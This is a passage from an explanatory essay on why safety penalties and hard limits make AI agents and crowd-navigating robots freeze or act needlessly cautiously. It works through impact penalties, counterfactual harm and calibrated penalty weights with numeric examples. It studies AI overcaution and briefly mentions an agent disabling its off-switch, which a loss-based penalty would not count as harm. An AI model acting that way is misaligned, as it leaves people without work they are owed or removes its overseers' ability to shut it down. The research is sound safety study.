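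In a later discussion of AUP, Krakovna argued that a stepwise baseline with long forecasts deals with most clinginess. Once the agent has acted, people's reactions become part of the new baseline, so it gains nothing by interfering with them. Before it acts, it prefers options that lead people to change less, which she considered good because it also discourages scapegoating. Turner still worried that an agent might restrict people in advance so that they couldn't react at all. Both relied on thought experiments, so it is unclear how often either incentive would determine a trained agent's behavior.

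This dispute directly affects paralysis. Suppose λ is 1, and publishing the cure earns 5 points, causes 1 unit of impact directly, and causes 10 more through what people do with it. If the agent is penalized for those reactions, publishing scores 5 − 11 = −6 and the agent chooses the no-op. If it isn't, publishing scores 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose another plan, talking a guard into smashing a door, earns the same points and causes the same direct and indirect impact. A penalty that measures only the amount of change must allow both plans or forbid both.

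### Whether a joint model would free the agent

When a robot moves through a crowd, predicting people's reactions usually lowers the expected harm, because people move out of the way. Under an impact penalty that covers reactions, predicting them usually raises the expected penalty, because everything people do with the agent's work counts as a further change. A better model of the patients would only give the agent with the cure a stronger reason to withhold it. The crate world has no people to predict, and the agent still stalls when λ is above 1. So a joint model of the agent and the people around it can't be a general remedy for over-conservatism under impact penalties.

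Including people's reactions in the forecast can help when those reactions would undo a change. In the earlier example, the agent leaves the front door open when it goes shopping, and the wind will then knock over a vase. If the agent's owner would get up and close the door, a forecast that includes the owner contains no broken vase, and the penalty for going shopping shrinks. The agent is free to act for much the same reason as the robot in the corridor, because somebody else does part of the work. A penalty based only on the vase doesn't count the owner's effort in closing the door.

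### Who pays when people step aside

The joint model penalizes people's detours. Taking the logarithm of its product gives a sum, with one term for how far each party strays from its preferred path. But the penalty depends on the spread of the forecast and isn't directly related to how much anyone minds moving.

Suppose the robot and an oncoming person have to move 30 cm further apart. The most probable split is proportional to the variances of their forecasts. If both have a standard deviation of 0.2 m, each moves 15 cm. If the robot's is 0.1 m and the person's is still 0.2 m, the person moves 24 cm and the robot moves 6 cm.

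The designer has some control over this split. In Trautman's model, the uncertainty around the robot's own goal reflects how precisely it must carry out its task, and could be half a metre for delivering plates. A designer who demands more precision than the task needs would leave other people to do more of the avoiding. Trautman writes that with a joint model "we are able to manipulate the responses of the agents" and so create space.

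This is far milder than getting somebody to smash a door, and people make the same small adjustments for one another all the time. But the robot still shifts a burden onto other people. We can't tell from the cafeteria trial how large that burden was, because Trautman measured emergency stops and the robot's travel time but not how far the diners detoured.

The courtesy term from work on autonomous cars is meant to account for burdens of this kind. Sun, Zhan and colleagues assumed that the human driver responds as well as possible to whatever the car does, which is close to the model that Trautman rejected as obnoxious. Their term compensates for this by penalizing the car when it leaves the driver worse off than in some alternative scenario.

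Suppose two people in a corridor each lose 1 point by stepping 10 cm aside. If the courtesy term's baseline is a world without the robot, they would have lost nothing, so the robot's penalty for passing between them is 2λ_c. If the baseline is the robot continuing as before, and it was already driving toward them, they would have had to step aside anyway, so the robot gets no penalty even though they are moving because of it.

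Penalizing the robot for these steps need not bring freezing back. Suppose that, under the robot-absent baseline, stopping in the corridor makes two people step around the robot, with the same inconvenience to them, and the robot loses 1 point for the delay. If it backs out instead, the people aren't inconvenienced and the robot loses 5 points.

| Robot's choice | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Pass between the two people | 2λ_c |
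| Stop where it is | 1 + 2λ_c |
| Back out of the corridor | 5 |

Stopping is worse than passing at every value of the weight λ_c. When λ_c is above 2.5, the robot backs out, so a heavy weight would make it retreat from every group it meets. Sun, Zhan and colleagues suggest learning λ_c from human drivers, or setting it higher when the car has no passengers.

The burden on each person is harder to determine. Sun, Zhan and colleagues treated this as information the car has, which is a strong assumption even for one driver on a road. In a corridor, 10 cm may be nothing to one person and a real difficulty to someone on crutches. The robot would need some way to tell these two people apart before it could share the effort fairly.

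## Measuring harm by closeness, by change or by loss to someone

Few machines can measure how much a detour harms the person who makes it, so designers give them a proxy that is easier to calculate and usually accompanies harm. Crowd planners use predicted distance or the probability of a collision, and impact penalties use the deviation measure. These proxies can indicate harm when nobody is worse off, and a machine that relies on them may then avoid a harmless action.

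### A brushed sleeve and a broken egg

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (2018) describes a planner that accepts a path only if the probability of hitting a person is below 1%. Suppose a robot's centre would pass 0.8 m from the expected position of a pedestrian's centre, and the two touch when their centres are 0.6 m apart. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the probability of contact is about 2.3%, so the planner rejects the path. At a slow walking pace, the robot might only brush the pedestrian's sleeve. A forklift truck passing at 5 m/s with the same 2.3% chance of contact would fail the test by the same amount, because the probability of a collision doesn't depend on its severity.

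Impact penalties often measure lost options instead. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* defines the reachability of state y from state x as

R(x; y) = the highest expected value of γ^N that any policy can achieve

Here N is the number of steps the agent takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the highest probability of ever reaching y from x.

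The simplest deviation measure built on this is unreachability, 1 − R(s; b), which rises as it becomes harder to get from the current state s back to the baseline b. Relative reachability takes an average over every possible state z:

d(s, b) = (1/|S|) · Σ max{R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0}

|S| is the number of states. Each term is the access the agent has lost to one state, and gains count as zero.

Suppose a room contains three vases, each either intact or broken, which makes eight possible states. With γ = 1 and a baseline in which all three are intact, the measures give these results:

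| Vases broken | States still reachable | Unreachability | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |

Under unreachability, an agent that has broken one vase receives no further penalty for breaking the others. Krakovna and colleagues found that this measure also failed in the crate world, whichever baseline they used. The agent can't restore the exact starting position after pushing the crate in any direction, so it receives the full penalty even for the harmless push. Relative reachability gives a larger penalty for wedging the crate in a corner, because that cuts off many more states. AUP is similar, but measures the ability to pursue goals instead of access to states.

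If the vases were three eggs and somebody had asked the agent for an omelette, breaking the eggs would score 0.875, the same as breaking the vases, even though that person would be better off. Krakovna and colleagues rely on the task reward to outweigh the penalty in such cases. That can work for the eggs, which the designer knew about, but the penalty also applies to every harmless change the designer didn't think to reward.

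The measure can also underestimate harm, because it counts only what the agent can reach. An agent that locks a door and keeps the key loses no access, so the measure records no harm even though everyone else is shut out.

### When better predictions stop the agent

Lindner and colleagues trace the inaction incentive to environments that are highly sensitive to small disturbances. An agent that goes to a shop stirs the air on the way, which can eventually alter the weather. Months later, the world will differ in countless details from how it would have been if the agent had stayed at home. If the deviation measure counts those details, every action looks like a huge intervention.

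How much this matters depends on which actions cause the large changes. If only firing a weapon does, a penalty that prevents it hardly interferes with the agent's work, but if ordinary movement causes them, the agent can't carry out any task.

A crude model of the world can hide the problem. Suppose a shopping trip earns 10 points and the penalty weight λ is 1. An agent with a crude model predicts 2 units of change, so the trip scores 8 and the agent goes. An agent with an excellent model predicts the same 2 units plus 50 from altered weather, so the trip scores 10 − 52 = −42 and the agent stays at home. Lowering λ to 0.1 would make the second agent go, but would also cut the penalty for breaking a vase to a tenth of its size.

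Lindner and colleagues advise against limiting the agent's foresight, because the agent needs it to avoid side effects. A coarser description of the world might help, such as one that records regional rainfall instead of air movement. But the disturbance can still show up in the rainfall, and an advanced agent might develop a finer description of its own.

A better model of how people make room helps a robot in a crowd freeze less, because its planner was already measuring roughly the right thing, collisions, but forecasting them wrongly. More accuracy doesn't help the shopping agent in this way. Its forecast is already accurate, but its measure counts changes nobody will mind, so a better forecast only gives it more of those changes to count.

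### Comparing probabilities

Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing probabilities instead of single courses of events, an idea they take from Armstrong and Levinstein. Let p(s | A) be the probability of state s if the agent takes actions A, and p(s | B) its probability under baseline actions B. Both are averages over all disturbances that don't come from the agent. The penalty depends on the difference between the two distributions.

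If the chance of rain on a certain day next spring is 30% whether or not the agent goes shopping, the trip has no measured effect on that day's weather, even though it may determine whether rain actually falls. But knocking over a vase raises the probability of a broken vase from almost zero to almost one, so the agent still has a reason to avoid it. As of 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of no impact penalty that compared probabilities this way.

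The method wouldn't get a robot through the three-person corridor. Many crowd planners already work with probabilities and still freeze.

It also can't help when the measure counts the wrong thing and the outcome is certain. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI system that runs a chemical plant. It earns reward for production and loses reward for each tonne of waste, relative to a baseline where the plant is shut. Several reactions make the same product, but some release toxic waste and others release harmless gases such as oxygen.

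Suppose one reaction earns 10 points and releases 4 tonnes of mostly toxic waste, while another earns 10 points and releases 6 tonnes of oxygen. Their scores are

toxic: 10 − 4λ

harmless: 10 − 6λ

The toxic reaction scores higher than the harmless one at every λ above zero, and once λ exceeds 2.5 the system scores best by shutting the plant. No penalty weight makes it choose the harmless reaction, even though its predictions are perfect and its baseline is sensible. Penalizing every change might also discourage a useful side effect, such as removing carbon dioxide from the air for free.

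If the penalty covered only toxic waste, the harmless reaction would score 10 at every weight, and the system would never need to shut down the plant. But someone would have to specify which waste is toxic. AUP could make this distinction if the designer chose auxiliary goals that toxic waste makes harder to achieve. Lindner and colleagues point out that the designer would then be specifying values, and could get them wrong.

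### Counting only what somebody loses

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, measure loss directly. They start from a common philosophical account, in which an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. Let a be the action, x the circumstances and y the outcome, and let U be how well off the person is. The harm, compared with a default action ā, is

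h(a, x, y) = Σ P(y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

The sum runs over the outcomes y* that might have followed from the default action. P is the probability of each outcome, given what actually happened. As in the courtesy term for autonomous cars, the cutoff at zero means a gain in one case can't cancel a loss in another. The agent then maximizes U − λh.

"Counterfactual Harm" illustrates this with two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Out of 100 patients, 80 survive under either treatment. With the first, the 20 who die would have died anyway. With the second, about 10 of the 20 who die would have recovered untreated, so the expected harm is 0.1 per patient. Doctors prefer the first treatment, but an agent that considers only survival rates would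 rate the two equally.

Another example shows how a loss-based measure can prevent needless caution. Alice has invested $80 and expects a return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80.

A conventional risk-averse assistant maximizes the expected return minus a multiple of the return's variance. The table shows the assistant's scores when that multiple is 0.004, and the expected harm to Alice if the default is to leave her investment alone.

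| Option | Expected return | Risk-averse score | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it alone | $100 | 60 | $0 |
| Make the clever trade | $110 | 70 | $0 |
| Cancel | $80 | 80 | $51 |
| Multiply by 20 | $2,000 | −14,000 | $158 |

The risk-averse assistant cancels the investment and turns down a free $10. Its objective penalizes the variance even though the market would have moved the same way without the assistant, much as SafeLife's simple penalty penalized agents for the spawners' cells. Richens and colleagues show that no degree of risk aversion leads this assistant to make the clever trade.

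An assistant that maximizes the expected return minus λ times the expected harm never cancels. The clever trade harms nobody, so it scores 110 at every weight and is the best option whenever λ is above about 12. The safe window therefore has no upper end. Below the window, the assistant multiplies the investment by 20, so the weight must still be large enough when harm is measured as loss.

Here too, the measured harm depends on the choice of default. Cancelling has an expected harm of $51 because the default is to leave the money invested. If the default were to cancel, cancelling would be harmless by definition, and the clever trade would count as harmful whenever the market fell.

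Richens and colleagues also applied the formula to a statistical model of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using no treatment as the default. Even with a heavy penalty, λ at 100, the best dose fell only from 19.3 to 17.3 mg a day. According to the model, a somewhat lower dose could avoid 90% of the harm and keep 98% of the benefit. However, this is only one drug, and its balance of benefit and harm is favourable.

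### Blaming the agent for the weather

Measuring counterfactual harm and comparing probabilities fail in opposite cases. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive, so a penalty that compares the survival rate with the untreated 50% would score them the same. To tell them apart, the agent has to compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened to that patient otherwise.

But in a sensitive environment, that comparison brings back the inaction incentive. Suppose a farmer has a 10% chance of losing 100 points to hail next summer, whether or not the agent goes shopping today. The trip disturbs the weather so much that hail with the trip is independent of hail without it. The probability that the farmer gets hail with the trip but would have escaped it otherwise is then 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so the expected harm is 9 points. The trip is equally likely to save the crop, but the formula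 ignores gains. With λ = 2, the agent loses 18 points for going to the shop.

Comparing probabilities would give the shopping trip a penalty of zero. A designer might therefore use counterfactual harm only over short periods, before small disturbances have time to grow, and compare probabilities over longer ones. This would exempt the trip, but the agent could no longer recognize a slow poison as harmful if it saved as many other people as it harmed.

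### What the data can't show

Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, built a similar penalty into a method that learns from recorded decisions. They define the harm rate as the probability that a person does worse under action a than they would have done under a reference action a′. Their agent maximizes

R(a) = Y(a) − β · HR(x; a, a′)

Here Y is the outcome, HR is the harm rate for people in state x, and β is the penalty weight. The method estimates the harm rate for each recorded decision and subtracts the penalty from the outcome. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then learns from the adjusted data.

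Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, so the researchers have to assume a correlation, ρ, between how well a person would do under one action and how well under the other. Suppose a drug is 1 point better than the reference treatment on average, and outcomes under each vary with a standard deviation of 1. By their formula for normally distributed outcomes, the drug harms 24% of patients if ρ is 0, but only about 1% if ρ is 0.9. Records of who took which drug and how they fared fit both figures equally well. A designer who assumes too low a correlation will overestimate the harm and make the agent too cautious.

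They tested the method on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months, with four possible drug combinations, one of which served as the reference. The table gives their estimates for policies trained with ρ = 0.

| Policy | Outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| No harm penalty | 6.06 | 0.268 |
| β = 3 | 5.32 | 0.122 |
| β = 5 | 5.11 | 0.081 |
| β = 7 | 5.10 | 0.065 |
| Treatment in the records | 3.35 | 0.383 |

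The heaviest penalty cut the harm rate by about three quarters and the outcome by 16%. That trade-off is much milder than in SafeLife, where a slightly heavier penalty could stop nearly all useful work.

The comparison leaves out the policy of giving everybody the reference treatment. Its harm rate is zero by definition, so it is this method's version of doing nothing, and a large enough β would favour it. Without that policy's outcome score, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from choosing better treatments and how much from defaulting to the reference treatment.

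The researchers also trained policies with ρ at 0.5 and 1. Harm rates again fell as β rose, but the rates for the comparison policies were identical at all three values of ρ. Since the formula makes every harm rate depend on ρ, the researchers may have used a single value of ρ to evaluate all the policies. If so, the results are a weaker test of the assumption than they appear.

### Letting a robot touch people

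Some roboticists have also replaced closeness with a measure nearer to injury. *Provably Safe and Efficient Motion Planning with Uncertain Human Dynamics* (Li, Figueroa and colleagues, 2021) studies a robot arm that helps a person put on a sleeveless jacket. The robot has to guide the armhole along the person's arm, so it can't keep its distance. A planner that forbids all contact may freeze, although a light touch would do no harm.

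Their planner accepts a path if it avoids the person or if any contact would be gentle. It measures the severity of a possible impact as

Ω = (e + 1) · |v_R − v_H| / (1/m_R + 1/m_H)

The robot and the person have velocities v_R and v_H and masses m_R and m_H, and e describes how strongly they bounce apart. Contact is acceptable if Ω stays below a set limit, so the robot can enter the space where the arm might be as long as it moves at nearly the same velocity as the arm.

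The researchers compared this planner with one that only avoided collisions. In the tightest test, the robot's gripper had to stay within 8 cm of the arm. The contact-tolerant planner finished in 11 planning rounds and 29 seconds, while the other took 49 rounds and 224 seconds. The stricter planner eventually finished, but the researchers suggest that it needed many more observations of the person's movements before its forecast was narrow enough to leave a path.

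On their project page, Li and colleagues report that the contact-tolerant planner was still much faster when they relaxed the limit to 8.5 cm, but the two planners performed similarly at 9 cm. Allowing contact helped only when space was very tight. The dressing test had one participant, so it can't show how well the planner would perform with people who move differently.

The simulations were larger, with 15 types of human behaviour and 30 trials per condition. A simulated robot had to reach a goal near a moving person. Neither planner caused an unsafe collision. The contact-tolerant planner needed significantly fewer steps, and fewer still with a higher force limit, but took longer to compute each plan.

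The safety guarantee depends on strong assumptions, including that the person moves smoothly and predictably, even during contact, and that nobody gets hurt once the robot has stopped. The second assumption resembles the exemption for standing still in passive safety, but the formula contains no such exemption. The relative velocity is 1.2 m/s whether a person walks into a stationary robot at that speed or the robot drives into a stationary person.

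For the same reason, contact tolerance is a better remedy when the robot moves with the crowd than when it moves against it. A robot moving with a stream of pedestrians has a low velocity relative to its neighbours, so it could accept an occasional touch. In the three-person corridor, the people are coming toward it. If they walk at 1.2 m/s and the robot advances at 0.3 m/s, the relative velocity is 1.5 m/s, and a reasonable force limit might still rule out every path. The robot would then need the people to slow down or turn aside, as a joint model predicts they will.

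### Bringing human values back in

Loss-based measures face a serious objection. Researchers developed impact penalties for agents whose designers can't write down everything people care about, but counterfactual harm requires U, a description of how well off people are, which these designers lack. If U leaves something out, the penalty will probably miss the same things as the task reward, so it won't be an independent safeguard. And if the designer did have a correct U, the agent could apparently just maximize it.

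The last step doesn't follow, because an agent that maximizes a correct U is still indifferent between the two medical treatments. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild conditions, any objective that depends only on actions, circumstances and outcomes will favour a needlessly harmful action in some changed environment. The proof doesn't establish how often such environments occur, but it shows that knowing what people value isn't enough to avoid harming them.

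A loss-based penalty lacks a useful protection. When AUP penalizes gains as well as losses, it can discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. Counterfactual harm measures only losses to people, so disabling the switch counts as harmless unless the utility function U already includes the value of being able to turn the agent off.

Measures of change don't avoid the problem entirely. Lindner and colleagues explain that they rest on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If so, a large change is more likely to be bad than good, and the agent can use change as a rough guide to what people want. But this guide can be wrong, as in the chemical plant example, where a designer who refuses to say which waste is toxic still ends up with an incorrect ranking of the reactions.

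U is much easier to specify for a robot in a corridor. In the few seconds it takes to pass somebody, a slow robot can hit them, block their way, make them walk further or startle them. Engineers can measure forces and detours, and they can recognize these harms without a complete theory of human values. The robot's effects also end quickly, so a small disturbance has little time to grow. If the designer misjudges a burden, the people affected can complain.

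The designer still has to choose the default carefully. A predict-then-plan robot in the three-person corridor expects somebody to walk into it even if it stands still. If standing still is the default, driving into that person at the same relative speed adds no harm under the formula, so the formula would allow it. Using the robot's absence as the default avoids this, because nobody would be hit if the robot weren't there.

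The more things a machine can affect, the harder it is to specify values for it. The plant's designers could look up which chemicals are toxic, and some reinforcement-learning agents also affect only a narrow range of things. A loss-based penalty could therefore make such agents less conservative, but an agent with wide powers would still be able to cause losses that its designers hadn't thought of.

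For unforeseen cases, Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent ask its designer for feedback when the penalty is high. An agent with a good plan and a large predicted impact could then check whether the impact is acceptable instead of abandoning the plan. This works only if someone can answer in time, and the robotaxis that stalled in San Francisco were waiting for this kind of help.

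## How strict the limit should be

A designer with a good measure of harm still has to decide how much harm to allow. A hard limit h, which crowd planners often use, sets the maximum amount. A penalty weight λ instead sets how much reward an agent must gain to accept more impact. At λ = 0.5, the agent accepts another unit of impact whenever it brings more than half a point of reward.

### An amount and a price

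A standard tool of optimization, the Lagrange multiplier, connects the two. Suppose the designer wants the plan with the highest reward U(p) among those whose impact D(p) is at most h. The method replaces the limit with a charge for exceeding it:

U(p) − λ·(D(p) − h)

The term λ·h is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the choice. Dropping it leaves U(p) − λ·D(p), the ordinary impact penalty. This is why Lindner and colleagues describe λ as the multiplier on an implied set of constraints.

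Every agent penalized for impact behaves as if it had a hard limit on impact, equal to the impact of the plan it picks. If another plan earned more reward with no more impact, it would score higher, and the agent would have picked it instead.

A hard limit can select a plan that no value of λ selects. In the earlier example with no safe window, a hard limit of 4.5 selects the careful plan (1 point for an impact of 4), but no value of λ does. An agent that followed the careless plan (1.5 points for an impact of 5) 80% of the time and otherwise did nothing would average 1.2 points for an impact of 4. The careful plan earns fewer points for the same average impact, so no λ makes it the best choice, even if the designer never wants the agent to follow the careless plan.

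*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which no fixed set of weights works. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much time as possible at a point between them, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Choosing at random between the available moves solves the problem. But if the designer rewards one region more than the other, the agent has no reason to visit the less rewarding one. If the rewards are equal, ignoring one region scores as well as visiting both.

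A penalty can work like a hard limit if it applies only when the agent breaks the limit. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) shows that an infinite penalty of this kind is equivalent to requiring the agent never to break the limit. If the agent only has to meet the limit on average, a large enough finite penalty works.

Hard limits also have a weakness, because they don't penalize impact below the limit. With the limit h at 4.5, the agent would choose a plan that gains 1.01 with an impact of 4.4 over one that gains 1 with an impact of 4. A small penalty on impact below the limit would prevent this.

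### Freezing for a moment or stalling throughout

When no moving plan meets a hard limit, the planner needs a fallback, which is usually to brake. But it checks again on the next round, perhaps a tenth of a second later, when the people have moved, so a frozen robot can set off again. In the two-person corridor, the gap reopens as the pair comes closer and the forecast narrows.

In the crate world, the penalty for reaching the goal never shrinks, however long the agent waits, so if λ is above 1, the agent stays inactive throughout.

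How long an agent stays idle depends less on whether the rule is a hard limit or a penalty than on whether the predicted harm goes away. A hard impact limit of 3 would keep an agent idle throughout if its only useful plans had impacts of 4 and 5. A robot can stay frozen for as long as pedestrians keep coming, and a penalized agent can start moving again once the animals in its path wander off.

### Lowering the weight until the agent acts

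Armstrong and Levinstein warn that lowering λ from a very high value could skip the safe range. Naiff and Goel point out that the method assumes the agent changes smoothly from safe but useless to effective but harmful, with a range in between where it is both safe and effective.

In the earlier example with a safe window, that range was 0.5 to 1. A designer who starts at 10 and lowers λ by 0.8 at a time will see the agent do nothing at 1.2 and follow the careless plan at 0.4. Lindner and colleagues warn that any fixed step size can cause such a jump, and that other common tuning procedures have the same problem.

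Halving λ each time would have worked here, because the sequence 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25, 0.625 ends inside the window. Halving will always land in a window whose upper end is more than twice its lower end. Such windows arise when the harmful plan has far more impact than the careful one. For example, if the careful plan gains 0.5 with an impact of 1, and the harmful plan gains 1 with an impact of 10, the agent chooses the careful plan for any λ between about 0.06 and 0.5.

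But adding 20 units of harmless change to both plans would close this window too, and the agent would switch directly from the no-op to the harmful plan at λ = 0.033.

Raising a hard limit from zero avoids this problem. If the careful plan has an impact of 4 and the careless plan has an impact of 5, the agent does nothing while the limit h is below 4, follows the careful plan from 4 up to 5, and follows the careless plan from 5 upward. Adding 100 units of harmless change to both plans would move the safe range to between 104 and 105 but leave its width the same. The designer would still need to raise h in steps smaller than one unit, and would need many more of them to reach the safe range.

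Both procedures also depend on the designer noticing when the agent has left the safe range. Naiff and Goel doubt that this is always possible, since the agent may foresee long-term effects that the designer doesn't. A setting might seem safe when the agent finishes its task but lead to damage a year later.

### Adjusting the weight after each outcome

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, propose adjusting the weight continually while the machine works. After each step, a controller observes a loss between 0 and 1, where 0 means no harm, and updates the weight. In the form where a higher λ means more caution, the rule is

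new λ = λ + η·(loss − α)

Here α is the target average loss, and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.5, a harm with a loss of 1 raises λ by 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. A harmless step lowers λ by 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025, so 19 harmless steps offset one harm, which matches the 5% target of one harm in 20 steps.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After n steps,

average loss = α + (final λ − initial λ)/(η·n)

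If λ can't rise forever, the last term shrinks toward zero as n grows, and the long-run average loss is at most α. λ will stop rising if the machine is "eventually safe", meaning that some level of caution, kept up for long enough, brings the average loss down to the target or below. The proof needs no other assumption about how the world behaves, so it holds even if an adversary chooses the events.

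The rule also gets an idle agent to act. Doing nothing causes no loss, so λ falls by 0.025 per step until some plan scores higher than doing nothing. In the example with a safe window, an agent that starts at λ = 3 begins to act after about 80 steps.

However, λ then keeps falling. Suppose each plan takes one step, and the careless plan always causes a loss of 1. Once λ drops to 0.49, the agent follows the careless plan and λ jumps to 0.965. The agent then follows the careful plan for 19 steps, until λ is back at 0.49. It therefore does harm once every 20 steps, which is as much as the target allows, even though a harmless plan was always available.

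In the example without a safe window, the agent follows the careless plan once and then does nothing for 19 steps. It meets the 5% target, as does the agent with a safe window, but it averages less than 0.08 points per step, compared with about 1.03 for the other. Calibration controls how often the agent does harm, but an agent can meet the target by alternating between harm and paralysis.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use the same form of update for their two-region problem. They prove that an agent that keeps switching policies as the weights change meets its limits in the long run, with a reward close to the best possible. But the designer can't stop updating and keep the current weights, because the policy in use at that moment may break the limits.

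### A robot among recorded pedestrians

Lekeufack and colleagues tested their controller on a simulated robot crossing a busy area, with pedestrians taken from a video in the Stanford Drone Dataset. The planner favoured paths that stayed close to the goal and far from where the nearest person was predicted to be, and λ set the weight given to distance from people. The controller adjusted λ to keep the robot's average distance from the nearest person at least 2 m.

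They compared it with a planner that had a hard limit. This planner used adaptive conformal inference (ACI) to draw a region around each person's predicted position, large enough to contain the true position a chosen percentage of the time, here 99%. The robot had to stay out of every region.

| Planner | Time to reach the goal | Collision | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.6 s | Yes | 0.16 m |
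| ACI, three settings | 24.7 to 27.2 s | Yes, in all three | 0.08 to 0.80 m |
| Adjusted λ, smallest η | 20.0 s | Yes | 0.61 m |
| Adjusted λ, three larger values of η | 16.2 to 17.4 s | No | 1.12 to 1.27 m |
| Fixed high λ | Never | No | 2.27 m |

The two cautious planners failed in different ways in the same scene. The one with a hard limit used ACI, which enlarged its regions after a wrong prediction, even if the mispredicted person was far from the robot's route. Sometimes this left no path, and the robot stopped until one opened. With a fixed high weight on the penalty, the robot got stuck far from the crowd and never arrived.

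The test covers only one video, with the same start and goal each time. Some of ACI's collisions happened when pedestrians walked into the stopped robot. Real pedestrians would probably have gone around it, but the recorded ones couldn't react.

The adjusted planner may have done well partly because its target was an average. With the three larger values of η, its average distance from the nearest person was 3.6 to 4.0 m, but for a tenth of the time it was within about 1.8 m. Long stretches in open space raised the average enough to offset these close passes, which a hard 2 m limit would have forbidden. The smallest η led to a collision because λ didn't rise quickly enough when people came near.

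Lekeufack and colleagues suggest that the same rule could adjust a hard limit, though they give no guarantee of how useful the resulting decisions would be. In the three-person corridor, h would loosen with each harmless moment until the robot tried a path between the people. It would loosen further if they made room and tighten if the robot bumped into somebody. The robot could benefit from people's cooperation without a joint model, but it would have to risk bumping into them to find out whether they would cooperate. If h had loosened among agile pedestrians, it would still be loose when the robot met someone on crutches.

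### Calibrating an impact penalty

Overman and Bayati apply the rule to a penalty modelled on AUP:

Δ(s, a) = Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

Here a₀ is the fallback action. Each q_i is a score from an overseer, which might be a smaller language model or a simple safety check, and these scores replace AUP's auxiliary goals. The formula leaves out AUP's division by SCALE because the controller tunes λ anyway.

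The agent needs more caution when its overseers are less reliable. Suppose no action is worth more than 6 points above the fallback, and every harmful action has a penalty of at least 12. A penalty weight of λ = 6/12 = 0.5 then rules out all harm, while a harmless action that gains 2 points with a penalty of 1 remains worthwhile until λ reaches 2. If errors in the overseers' scores cut the smallest penalty on a harmful action to 6, the λ needed to guarantee safety doubles to 1. The range of λ that rules out harm but still permits the harmless action then shrinks from between 0.5 and 2 to between 1 and 2.

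The text adventure games described earlier come from the MACHIAVELLI collection. In Overman and Bayati's tests, the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated how useful each option was. Five overseers, all running the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the options for harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and loyalty. The loss was the number of ethical violations beyond those of the least harmful option. The table gives averages over ten runs of 100 steps each, with λ starting at 0 and η at 0.1.

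| Game | Target | Violations | Highest λ reached | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hero of Kendrickstone* | 5% | 6.2% | 0.82 | 39.5 |
| | 10% | 10.9% | 0.57 | 49.0 |
| | 15% | 12.7% | 0.49 | 55.5 |
| *Pendragon Rising* | 5% | 6.1% | 0.89 | 316 |
| | 10% | 8.2% | 0.76 | 332 |
| | 15% | 12.0% | 0.71 | 343 |

Stricter targets raised λ and lowered the reward. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, the strictest target, 5%, left the agent with 39.5 points, hardly more than the 35 it would have earned by always taking the fallback. Rewards varied so much between runs that this difference could easily be due to chance.

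Violations slightly exceeded the 5% target in both games, and Overman and Bayati suggest that 100 steps were too few in *Hero of Kendrickstone*. Their guarantee is loose over such short runs. If the agent always takes the fallback once λ reaches 0.8, the guaranteed upper limit on the violation rate over 100 steps is 5% + (0.8/0.1 + 1)/100 = 14%. Over 10,000 steps, it would be 5.09%.

### Learning from harm that has already happened

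The controller raises λ only after someone has observed a harm. Suppose a harmful action earns 2 points and has a penalty of 1, and λ starts at 0. With η = 0.5 and α = 0.05, the agent causes harm five times before λ passes 2. Starting with a high λ avoids these early harms, but λ then falls until the agent causes harm.

This may be acceptable for spilled drinks, but not for deaths or other irreversible harm. An agent that caused one catastrophe in 10,000 steps would easily meet a 5% target. Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and see it as a complement to monitoring each action. Setting the target to zero wouldn't solve the problem. λ would then never fall, so each harm would make the agent permanently more cautious, and the first harm would still have to happen before λ rose.

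The observations also have to be accurate. Overman and Bayati show that the effect of bounded delays in reporting harm shrinks over a long run. Consistently understating losses is worse, because the true average can stay above the target by the size of the error. In the text games, separate calls to Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the violations, so the results include only those it detected.

The guarantee for the impact penalty also assumes that the fallback action is harmless. In the text games this was true by definition, because the loss counted only violations beyond those of the least harmful option. The assumption would be false for a car on a highway whose fallback is to do nothing.

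If the fallback itself causes harm, the update rule can lock the agent into it. Suppose the fallback causes harm in 10% of steps and the target is 5%. With η = 0.5, λ rises by an average of 0.025 for every step spent on the fallback. The higher λ gives the agent even less reason to do anything else, so the harm continues and λ keeps rising. A robot whose fallback is to stand still could get stuck this way in a stream of pedestrians, with every bump making it less likely to move. The planner that Lekeufack and colleagues tested is partly protected against this, because a higher λ favours distance from people, so the robot would back away if it had room.

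## Robots trained with collision penalties

Some robots learn to navigate crowds by reinforcement learning in simulation, with a reward for reaching the goal and penalties for hitting people or coming too close to them. Such a robot could freeze for the same reason as a crowd planner or for the same reason as an impact-penalized agent.

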